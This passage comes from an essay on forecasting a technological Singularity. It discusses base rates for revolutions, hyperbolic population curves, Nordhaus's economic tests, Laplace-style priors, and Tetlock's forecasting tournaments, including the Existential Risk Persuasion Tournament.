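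In December 2011 an American official called Assad's government the equivalent of a "dead man walking". That winter an American forecasting tournament asked whether he would still be president at the end of January 2012, and he was. By 2023 the Arab League had readmitted Syria, which suggests that its neighbours expected him to stay. The official turned out to be right thirteen years later, but he gave no deadline, so nobody can score his forecast. Odds given after Aleppo fell would be easy to score, but they would show only that the forecaster was following the news. To test a forecaster's foresight, we would need their odds on Assad from before 27 November and their odds on other dictators who are still in power.

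Nepal's government fell even faster. It banned most social media on 4 September 2025, police killed at least 19 protesters on 8 September, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day. How hard this was to foresee depends on what was being forecast. Nepal had had more than a dozen governments since it abolished its monarchy in 2008, so the average one lasted less than a year and a half. Someone who knew only that could have given Oli roughly an even chance of leaving office within a year. A forecaster should have given a much lower probability to crowds setting fire to the parliament building. If someone claims to have predicted "the fall of the government", we should ask which of these events they meant.

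### How far the comparison with the Singularity goes

The comparison does answer the objection that an event can't have a probability because it will happen only once. The Iranian revolution involved a particular ayatollah, a shah with cancer and a particular American president. It still belonged to a class of events with a base rate of about 2% a year, and a model could sort countries into riskier and safer groups using four crude variables. The people closest to the revolution found it unthinkable because their view of events was limited.

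With a base rate of 2% a year, experts who say "no revolution this year" are right 98% of the time. The CIA's failure to predict the Iranian revolution is therefore no reason to ignore experts who say that no Singularity is coming, though some believers in the Singularity argue that it is. The record of missed revolutions is a reason to distrust anyone who says 0%, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate from 2% to 20%.

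We need past cases to choose between those numbers, and in this respect forecasting the Singularity is mostly unlike forecasting political instability. The Task Force had more than a hundred outbreaks of instability in thousands of country-years, which is enough data that a forecaster's prior beliefs hardly affect the estimate. A forecaster of the Singularity has at most Hanson's few jumps in growth.

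Counting the years without a Singularity doesn't help much either. By Laplace's rule of succession, after n years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m/(n + m + 1). If we start counting in 1956, when artificial intelligence got its name, there have been 70 years without a Singularity and 74 remain until 2100, so the chance is 74/145, or 51%. If we start with the first farmers, about 10,000 years ago, it is 74/10,075, or 0.7%. Neither figure should be taken seriously as an estimate. Moving the starting date of a study of political instability from 1955 to 1980 would still leave plenty of cases and would be very unlikely to change the answer seventyfold.

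A Singularity might also be easier to forecast than a revolution because its causes would be easier to observe. Iranians had good reasons to hide what they thought of the Shah. With AI, outsiders can track how many chips companies buy, how much electricity the data centres use, and which tasks the machines can do. Companies keep some results secret, but they also like to advertise their progress. A forecaster who followed these figures would be much better informed than someone trying to guess public opinion in Tehran in 1978.

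She could still miss the moment of change. In Russia everyone could see that the soldiers were unhappy, but nobody knew how little it would take for them to stop obeying. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described may have a similar hidden threshold. Suppose every improvement that machines make to themselves allows another that is 90% as large. The improvements then add up to ten times the first, and the process fades out. At 95%, they add up to twenty times the first. At 100% or more, the total grows without limit until something else stops it. Early on, these three processes would look almost the same, so even a forecaster who could measure every chip in the world would have to estimate the percentage.

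Forecasts can also affect what they forecast. If Iranians had believed a prediction that millions would march on a certain day, many more would have marched, unless the Shah had also believed it and sent in the army first. A widely believed forecast of a Singularity could similarly attract money to AI research or persuade governments to restrict it. This effect makes both revolutions and a Singularity harder to predict, but forecasters can allow for it, as they do when a poll showing a close election increases turnout.

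## Growth data: extrapolating to a Singularity and testing for one

Political scientists can count past outbreaks of instability, but there has been no Singularity to count. Some researchers have therefore fitted a curve to a long record of growth and looked for the date at which it goes to infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published such a curve for world population in the journal *Science*. Its date is Friday, 13 November 2026:

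N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and it was typically off by only about 7%. The table compares the formula's predictions for later years with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
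| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For 7 October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion. Von Foerster and his colleagues allowed a margin of 5.5 years on the date, but even making it 11 years later, in late 2037, gives more than 10 billion people in 2020. The formula also covers the years before 2026, so people could see that the forecast had failed before the date arrived.

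For a long time, though, the formula seemed to be doing well. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had fallen below the rate the formula implies much earlier. That rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which is 1.7% in 1970 and 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate was about 2% in 1970 and about 1.7% in 1990. Population stayed ahead for another twenty years only because it had a head start.

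### Why the population curve broke

The 1960 curve is hyperbolic, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. If the first takes 500 years, the next take 250, 125 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 1,000 years.

Human population could plausibly have grown like this because more people have more ideas, and the better techniques that result feed more people. An invention also costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Korotayev (2018) cites the economist Michael Kremer's version of this argument in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*.

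The loop broke when people who became richer and better educated began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Birth rates had already fallen in much of Europe by 1958, so a demographer might have expected the same elsewhere, but a curve fitted to world totals did not show that decline.

Korotayev defends the 1960 forecast by saying that von Foerster and his colleagues meant that the old pattern of growth would have to end, not that population could become infinite. That is a fair reading, since they were arguing for population control, but it makes the forecast much easier to satisfy, because any growth that would otherwise become infinite has to stop first. The formula doesn't show whether it will stop in an explosion, a famine or a fall in the birth rate.

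Machines could in principle restore the feedback loop between economic growth and research. If they did research as well as people do, a company could use its profits to add researchers without any growth in population. The old acceleration may resume for this reason, but that prediction relies on a claim about machines, which two thousand years of population data can't support.

### Curves with other dates

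Korotayev collected earlier attempts to date the Singularity and added two of his own. The table lists these with two other well-known fits, one by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette and one by the economist David Roodman.

| Who | What they fitted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Phases of human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| Rein Taagepera, 1976 | World output | 2005 |
| Sergey Grinchenko, 2001 | Milestones of evolution | 1981 |
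| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population, output and share prices | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Alexander Panov, 2003 | 20 milestones since the origin of life | 2004 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's milestones again | 2027 |
| Korotayev, 2018 | 27 milestones since the origin of the Milky Way | 2029 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (median) |

Panov and Korotayev got dates 23 years apart from the same list because they used different methods. Korotayev's method counts how many milestones occur per year. For the longer list, which Kurzweil took from the physicist Theodore Modis, the best fit is about 2/(2029 − t) milestones per year, where t is the year. That is one milestone per thousand years two thousand years before 2029, and one per century two hundred years before. The fit accounts for 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev is impressed that Modis and Panov compiled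 their lists from entirely different sources.

But anyone who remembers recent events better than distant ones will produce this pattern. Suppose a historian lists one great event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, and a hyperbola fits them perfectly, with its singularity in the year the historian is writing. A historian who made the same kind of list in 1500 would find a singularity in 1500. Modis and Panov both wrote soon after 2000, so their agreement on a date in the 2020s is much less surprising.

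The population data are better because nobody chose which people to count, but they don't determine a date either. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99 also fits them reasonably well and puts the singularity around 2100.

Roodman's model handles some of this uncertainty. It includes random variation in growth in each period, so it gives a range of dates instead of a single one. That range reflects chance within the process he modelled, but not the possibility that the process itself has stopped, as it did for population.

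Kurzweil and Korotayev draw opposite conclusions from the same milestones. Kurzweil expects explosive change, while Korotayev thinks the projected date of the Singularity marks a turning point after which change will slow down. Korotayev argues that this slowdown began in the 1970s. Both conclusions are compatible with the data up to 2000.

An observer can at least check whether growth is still accelerating. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating p, the percentage by which a quantity's yearly increase rises when the quantity itself grows by 1%. Growth is exponential when p is 1. If p stays above 1, the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date unless a physical limit, such as electricity or computer memory, stops it. A claim of a Singularity therefore requires a period in which p is above 1 and no such limit applies.

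The population curve of 1960 has a p of about 2, meaning that the annual increase is proportional to roughly the square of the population. In the mid-1960s the world was adding about 70 million people a year. By the late 1980s the population was about 55% larger, so the formula predicted an annual increase of about 170 million. The actual increase was about 90 million, which makes p about 0.6. Running this test in 1990 would have shown that growth was no longer hyperbolic, even though the population was still above the curve's prediction. The same test on machine intelligence would need an agreed way to measure intelligence.

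### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, started from a theory instead of extrapolating a growth curve. He asked what conditions the economy would have to meet for better computers to make it grow without limit, then looked for signs of those conditions in American statistics.

His answer depends mainly on how easily firms can substitute computers for everything else. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. If firms then use three times as much computing per worker, they spend 50% more on it relative to wages, and computing becomes a larger part of the economy. If they use only one and a half times as much, they spend 25% less, and further improvements in computers matter less and less. Economists call this response the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second.

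In Nordhaus's model, an elasticity that stays above 1 eventually makes computing nearly the only input that matters. Computers then produce output, and people invest part of it in more and better computers. He simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are rising by 200% a year because total income grows faster than their share shrinks.

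Growth in this model keeps speeding up but doesn't become infinite on any particular date, so Nordhaus set a threshold of 20% growth a year, at which output doubles in just under four years. Other economic models do produce an event like *Science*'s Doomsday, with output becoming infinite at a finite date. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), this happens because machines generate data that make machines more productive, and neither the machines nor the data could cause it alone.

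Nordhaus's six main tests are about production, but he also considered whether consumers might cause a boom by moving their spending towards goods that technology makes cheaper. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, consumers have tended to move away from such goods, which slows growth by about 0.1% a year. He found that even a shift towards them would not have produced a Singularity.

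| What he measured | Counts for a Singularity | Counts against | What he found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Below 1 | About 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Steady or slowing | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising towards 100% | Steady or falling | Rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
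| Capital per unit of output | Rising ever faster | Steady or falling | Falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information technology's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Steady or falling | Rising slowly |
| Productivity in industries outside information technology | Speeding up | No broad acceleration | No broad acceleration by 2014 |

The last test addresses a complaint by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss most of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, the firms that use them would seem to be getting more productive for no visible reason, but he found no such unexplained gains. Popper wanted this kind of independent check from anyone who rescues a theory by blaming the measurements.

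Two of the six tests were positive, and Nordhaus extrapolated their trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the share keeps rising by 0.47 points a year, it will reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. Extrapolating the other positive test gave a date more than a century away. He concluded that the Singularity is not near.

He called the extrapolation "primitive", and it is the weakest part of the paper. Capital's share was then about 40% and, by his measure, had risen about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990. At that rate it would take 200 years, not 85, to reach 80%. A straight line also contradicts his model, in which the changes speed up. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as higher rents on housing.

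The tests are more useful than the dates because they show what to look for. They work best if a Singularity spreads gradually through the existing economy. If machines began to design better machines while still a small part of the capital stock, figures from inside AI companies would probably change first, and national statistics might give little warning.

### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now repeats three of Nordhaus's six tests every month and adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to get, and unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular figures for it.

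Nordhaus expected capital per unit of output to rise as a Singularity approached. The Stanford economists dropped this measure because, they argue, each machine in a fully automated economy would produce more and more, so the ratio would eventually fall. If they are right, one of Nordhaus's negative results was not evidence for or against an approaching Singularity.

The ratings on 1 July 2026 were:

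| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; two measures of productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy use |
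| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An earlier edition of its ratings still listed interest rates as neutral. They are worth watching because they could move before output does. People who expect to be rich soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. But heavy government borrowing can also push rates up.

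Two of the twelve indicators are rated as strong evidence, but that rating needn't reflect anything that has happened since the arrival of modern AI. To rate an indicator, the lab works out what range of values to expect if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A value in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence, and one in the next 15% counts as mild. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 and kept rising will therefore end up near the top. The lab's notes describe both of the strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend. The lab chose this method deliberately, because Nordhaus's theory predicts a long rise in capital's share.

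Even with no transformation, two or three of twelve unrelated indicators would land in the top 20% by chance. Six of the actual indicators did, but several of them measure much the same thing.

Other economists see a larger effect in the recent figures. According to Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that American technology companies had increased their output while cutting jobs, and concluded that AI "is making a large contribution to productivity growth". This is compatible with the neutral rating, because one industry can do very well without moving the national average much. The contribution he describes is also far short of a Singularity. Even if AI doubled American productivity growth from 1% to 2% a year, growth would still be far below Nordhaus's 20%.

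Six neutral ratings should hardly lower a forecast of a 20% chance of a Singularity by 2100, because someone who makes that forecast doesn't expect output to be accelerating in 2026. The ratings should lower confidence in a Singularity by 2030 more.

### Did anyone foresee the Industrial Revolution?

The last great acceleration suggests how hard such a change could be to notice while it is happening. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites estimates that productivity in England grew by about 2% per decade before the age of steam and about 5% per decade between roughly 1760 and 1840. Over twenty years, that is a rise of 10% instead of 4%. Nobody at the time had national statistics, and a few bad harvests could easily have hidden that difference.

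The leading economists of the period didn't expect lasting growth. In 1776, the year James Watt's steam engines went into commercial use, Adam Smith wrote that a country could acquire all the riches its soil and climate allowed and then advance no further. Malthus argued from 1798 onwards that population would keep catching up with the food supply. Some people did foresee the machines. Erasmus Darwin published a poem in 1791 that predicted steam-powered boats, carriages and flying machines. But predicting a steam carriage is different from predicting that the whole economy will grow many times faster. The name "the Industrial Revolution" became common only in the 1880s.

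This evidence is anecdotal, since nobody surveyed opinion in 1780. It suggests that experts can live through such a change without recognising it, and that the lack of any sign in the growth figures is weaker evidence than it seems. It doesn't make another such change more likely, any more than the CIA's mistake about Iran made other revolutions more likely.

English productivity data also complicate Hanson's picture of history as steady eras separated by abrupt jumps. In his figures, the economy doubles about 60 times faster under industry than under farming, but English productivity growth rose by a factor of only 2.5 during the eighty years usually called the Industrial Revolution. Some of the difference arises because productivity excludes population growth, but much of the acceleration must have come later. So although the jump was abrupt compared with ten thousand years of farming,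 it was slow on the scale of a human life.

### How special is one lifetime?

The writer Freddie deBoer thinks it is arrogant to expect a Singularity in one's own lifetime. He calls his argument the temporal Copernican principle. If humanity lasts 300,000 years, a person who lives for 100 is alive for 0.033% of its history (deBoer mistakenly says 0.33%). She should therefore be very surprised if the most important period fell within her lifetime. She should be even more suspicious of the idea because people like to think that their own times matter.

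Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the argument fails when applied to past events. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether a warning of American missiles was real. By deBoer's reasoning this timing is an astonishing coincidence, but it is unsurprising because the worst nuclear scare could only happen after nuclear weapons were invented.

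Alexander says the right fraction depends on the kind of event. Asteroids strike at random times, so deBoer's 0.03% is correct for the biggest strike. The greatest playwright is equally likely to be any human, and about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. A great invention is more likely when technology is advancing quickly. World output has tripled since deBoer was born, and Alexander estimates that this is about 20% of all economic progress, measured in doublings. Using productivity instead gives 15%, which he takes as the chance that the greatest advance so far falls in deBoer's lifetime. A Singularity in Hanson's sense would be a change as large as farming or industry. There have been two of those, so he doubles the figure to get about 30%.

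Alexander is clearly right that inventions don't arrive at random times. His 30% figure is less secure, because the share of progress depends on when you start counting. By Hanson's count, the economy has doubled about 26 times since the beginning of the hunting era. A tripling is 1.6 doublings, or 6% of the total. Multiplying that by two, as Alexander does, gives 12%.

The same history can give almost any answer. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of a third great jump by 2100:

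- She could count years. Two jumps in 300,000 years imply a chance of about 0.05% in the next 74.
- She could count doublings. Two jumps in 26 doublings is one in every 13, and at the recent pace there will be about three more doublings by 2100. That gives about 20%.
- She could compare the lengths of the eras. Hanson's three completed eras lasted 7, 9 and 16 doublings. If the industrial era is no different in kind, it was equally likely from the start to be the shortest of the four, the second shortest, the third or the longest. It has already passed 7 and 9, which leaves two possibilities. So there is roughly a 50% chance that it will end before its sixteenth doubling, which Hanson expects around 2075.

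The second and third methods are more sensible than the first, but they rest on only two or three past cases. One of the three eras in the last method is the growth of animal brains. If she leaves it out because brains aren't an economy, the industrial era has already outlasted every era on the list, and the method can't give her a date.

Alexander offers such numbers only as a starting point. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, he says, but a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the window should forget that figure. Likewise, what people can see of AI should count for more than any estimate based on a fraction of history. DeBoer could agree and add that people are bad at judging what they see when it flatters them, which is his best point and one that Alexander doesn't rebut with his arithmetic.

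### Counting inventions

A forecaster can count inventions instead of eras. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff assembled many reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI, including the effect of new species on older ones, the power of governments and companies over individuals, and the rate at which manufacturers recall faulty products. Depending on the class and on how he combined them, his estimates of the chance that such an AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of human resources it would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%.

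Freitas-Groff's estimate for inventions is the most relevant to a Singularity. He estimated that between 1.25% and 17.8% of major inventions transform society. He used a standard formula for estimating a frequency from a few cases, (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. If you list ten major inventions and one of them transformed society, the formula gives 1.5/11, or about 14%. If you list a hundred and still count only one, it gives 1.5%. The result depends mostly on how many inventions you consider major, which Freitas-Groff admits is subjective.

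The problem is worse for extinction because there are no successes to count. The numerator is then just the 0.5 that the formula includes only to keep the estimate from being zero.

Freitas-Groff knows that two people can keep proposing different reference classes indefinitely. He replies that the exercise at least shows which class someone needs to defend an extreme number. For example, a person who thinks extinction is likely has to rely on what humans did to other large animals. This is useful in an argument, but it doesn't help someone who has no preferred class and wants to know what to believe.

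### Seventy years without success

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for a prior that uses even less information. He wanted to estimate when people will build AGI, but his method also works for a Singularity. It generalises Laplace's rule, which gave a 51% chance of a Singularity by 2100 when counting from 1956 and 0.7% when counting from the beginning of farming.

The forecaster first chooses the chance of success in the first year and calls it 1/a. Each failure then makes her slightly more pessimistic, so that after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + a). To find the chance of success at some point in the next m years, she multiplies together the chances of failing in each of them and subtracts the result from 1. Nearly everything cancels, leaving:

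m / (n + m + a − 1)

Laplace's rule, the case a = 2, gives a 50% chance in the first year, which nobody in 1956 should have believed. The table shows the results for more cautious choices of a, counting 70 failed years since 1956 and 74 remaining until 2100.

| a | Chance in the first year | Chance within 74 years, before any failures | Chance by 2100, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 51% |
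| 300 | 0.33% | 20% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9% | 6.5% |

With a = 2, seventy years of failure cut the chance in half. With a = 300, they reduce it only from 20% to 17%, because someone who expected success about once in 300 years wouldn't be surprised by 70 years without it. The evidence barely changes the two more believable answers, which differ because one forecaster chose a = 300 and the other chose a = 1,000.

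Increasing a makes the starting date matter less. If the forecaster starts counting in 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer, there have been 189 years of failure. The probability then falls from 51% to 28% with a = 2, but only from 17% to 13% with a = 300.

She still has to decide what counts as an attempt, the question on which Alexander and deBoer disagreed. Years are easy to count, but researchers do far more work on AI in a year now than they did in 1960. Suppose that over the next 74 years they do ten times as much research per year as they have averaged since 1956. If an attempt is an average past year's worth of research, there have been 70 attempts and there will be 740 more by 2100. With a = 300, the chance of success by then is 67%, compared with 17% when each year counts as one attempt.

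## Forecasting tournaments on events called unique

Counting years, doublings or inventions doesn't yield a single number, so people often ask forecasters with a good record instead. That record also bears on the objection that a unique event can't have a probability. In a podcast interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described putting all the events that intelligent people call unique into one set and asking forecasters for the probability of each. If the forecasters do well on the set, Tetlock says, "maybe the allegedly unique events aren't so unique after all".

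Tetlock reports that over hundreds of unique events the best forecasters were fairly well calibrated. If numbers for such events were worthless, events that forecasters put at 80% would happen no more often than events they put at 20%. The best forecasters also mostly stayed good over time, instead of falling back towards the average as lucky guessers would.

A good tournament result refutes the general claim that nobody can usefully put a number on a unique event, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast was good. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.10 on 99 questions and gets the worst possible score, 1, on the hundredth. Her average rises only to 0.109. If the hundredth question was about the Singularity, a reader could hardly tell from her average how badly she did on it.

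### Experts and superforecasters

Tetlock was collecting probabilities from political experts by 1988, and published the main results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, describes how each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. An expert who gave these 2, 5 and 3 points was stating probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, whereas random guessing would give each outcome a third.

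*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits these results. Experts forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields, and they also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But the book didn't show that experts were no better than the chimpanzee, and Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

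The experts became less accurate as they looked further ahead. Tetlock once wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a smaller drop than the reviewer had expected from such statements. Most of the book's "long-term" questions covered only three to five years.

Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, was much larger. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and won every year by a wide margin. Thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project assigned some at random to teams, and gave others training that took less than an hour. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the training improved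 Brier scores by 6 to 11%.

At the end of each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Their predictions generally remained better than other people's in later years, which is good evidence of skill. The superforecasters weren't necessarily experts on the subjects they forecast.

These questions had short horizons, with the average forecast made 76 days before the question closed. Open Philanthropy's review describes an unpublished analysis of accuracy over longer periods. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. This suggests their skill fades slowly, but a year is still short compared with the time until 2100.

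### How precise can a forecast be?

Even if forecasters can tell likely events from unlikely ones, "23%" may not tell us more than "unlikely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. They rounded each forecast as if the forecaster had used vague language and scored it again.

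Friedman and colleagues tried several degrees of vagueness. Intelligence analysts who write only "we assess that" in effect divide probabilities into two categories, above and below 50%. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make three categories, and a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven. The researchers moved each forecast to the middle of its category, so a forecast of 70% became 75% with two categories and 83% with three. If the exact numbers had been noise, this would have done no harm, and it might even have helped by making overconfident forecasters less extreme.

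| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Median loss with 7 equal categories | With 3 | With 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, so even the untrained forecasters knew something. Rounding made every group's scores worse, and it hurt the best forecasters most. The percentages for superforecasters look large partly because their scores are close to zero. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounded to two categories, her forecast becomes 25% and scores 0.0625, which is over 150 times higher but still a good score.

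Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many probability categories each person could use before further precision stopped helping. The average superforecaster could use about eleven, each roughly nine percentage points wide. That supports treating a superforecaster's estimates of 20% and 40% as meaningfully different, but not estimates of 20% and 22%.

Ordinary forecasters did worse with extreme numbers. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everyone's forecasts between 0% and 14% to about 7%, the median logarithmic score improved by 7.5%. Many people who said that something was almost impossible had evidently been too sure. A sceptic who puts the probability of the Singularity near zero may be making the same mistake, although rounding superforecasters' low forecasts made their scores much worse.

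### Forecasts for 25 years

Tetlock also collected much longer-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, as well as questions about secessions and changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues could score the last of these forecasts only in 2022. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

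The table compares the forecasters with someone who gives every case the correct base rate. This comparison is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew what the base rate would be.

| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Brier score using the base rate | Forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 | 0.105 | 0.05 (specialists) |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 | 0.174 | about 0.15 (specialists and others alike) |

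Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat both the base rate and the other forecasters. According to a follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, if you pick one country that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't, there is about a 97% chance that a specialist had rated the first as likelier to do so, compared with 89% for the other forecasters. Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

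The evidence for this result is thin. The five changes involve only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, because Tetlock asked about two of them in both years. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Many of the countries were also easy to forecast, since few people expected Sweden or Brazil to build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues admit all this, but reply that the specialists still did better when the analysis included only the three countries that went nuclear.

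So long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, but its accuracy seems to depend on the subject. A country that wants a nuclear bomb needs a weapons programme, which takes years and is hard to hide completely. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering of bombs is much better understood than the politics of borders. Forecasting a Singularity probably involves both kinds of problem. A specialist can estimate how much computing power companies will have in five years, but predicting how governments and markets will respond is more like predicting border changes.

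In 1997 Tetlock also asked about an event that hadn't happened since 1945, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. None was used, so the specialists got better scores. But if one had been used before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 compared with 0.73. People who give a disaster a low probability will look like better forecasters as long as it doesn't happen.

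Trusting the specialists more doesn't help with the longer forecasts. They put the chance of nuclear use in the next 100 years at 40%, and the others put it at 42%.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

Open Philanthropy wanted to learn from older forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. There are plenty of these, but its reviewer found that many were too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, forecasters predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess computer had beaten the world champion by then, but it couldn't do anything else. Forecasters that year also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The early internet satisfies that if wide access means thousands of people, but not if it means billions.

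Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers found two sources for the real figure, but the sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Someone who forecasts world output in 2100 is likewise relying on future economists to keep measuring it the same way.

The older forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The reviewer usually couldn't compare their forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, either. He found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided these problems.

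This lack of evidence doesn't show that long-range forecasts fail. A forecaster of the Singularity can avoid several of the problems by giving a probability, a date and a threshold. That will help people score the forecast later, but we still can't tell today how good such forecasts are.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 superforecasters and experts to estimate the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with four stages over four months. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams. The institute paid them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, hoping that the better arguments would change people's minds.

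The institute couldn't pay for accuracy about extinction by 2100 in the same way, so it tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. Suppose a participant's own estimate is 5%, and she expects the superforecasters' median to be 1%. She reports both numbers, and the institute can check the second immediately. If everyone in a group is well informed and trying to work out the truth, the easiest way to predict the group's answer may be to work out the truth too.

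The weakness is that a group can agree and be wrong. A participant who knows that the others are overlooking something does best by predicting their mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, or people with common opinions may just find it easier to guess what others think.

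The two groups had these medians for the year 2100:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The groups disagreed more about AI, in percentage points, than about any other risk. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. Individuals also differed in ways the medians don't show. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant recalled a teammate who thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world.

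Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had substantially changed the other's mind. If each side had considered the other well informed, their estimates should have moved closer together.

Some of the reasons may lie in the tournament itself. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Participants wrote afterwards that there were too many questions, that replies took days, and that many teammates never joined the discussion. One biologist couldn't convince the superforecasters, partly because the rules forbade sharing dangerous information. Many participants hardly heard any good arguments, so the tournament doesn't show that such arguments can't change people's estimates.

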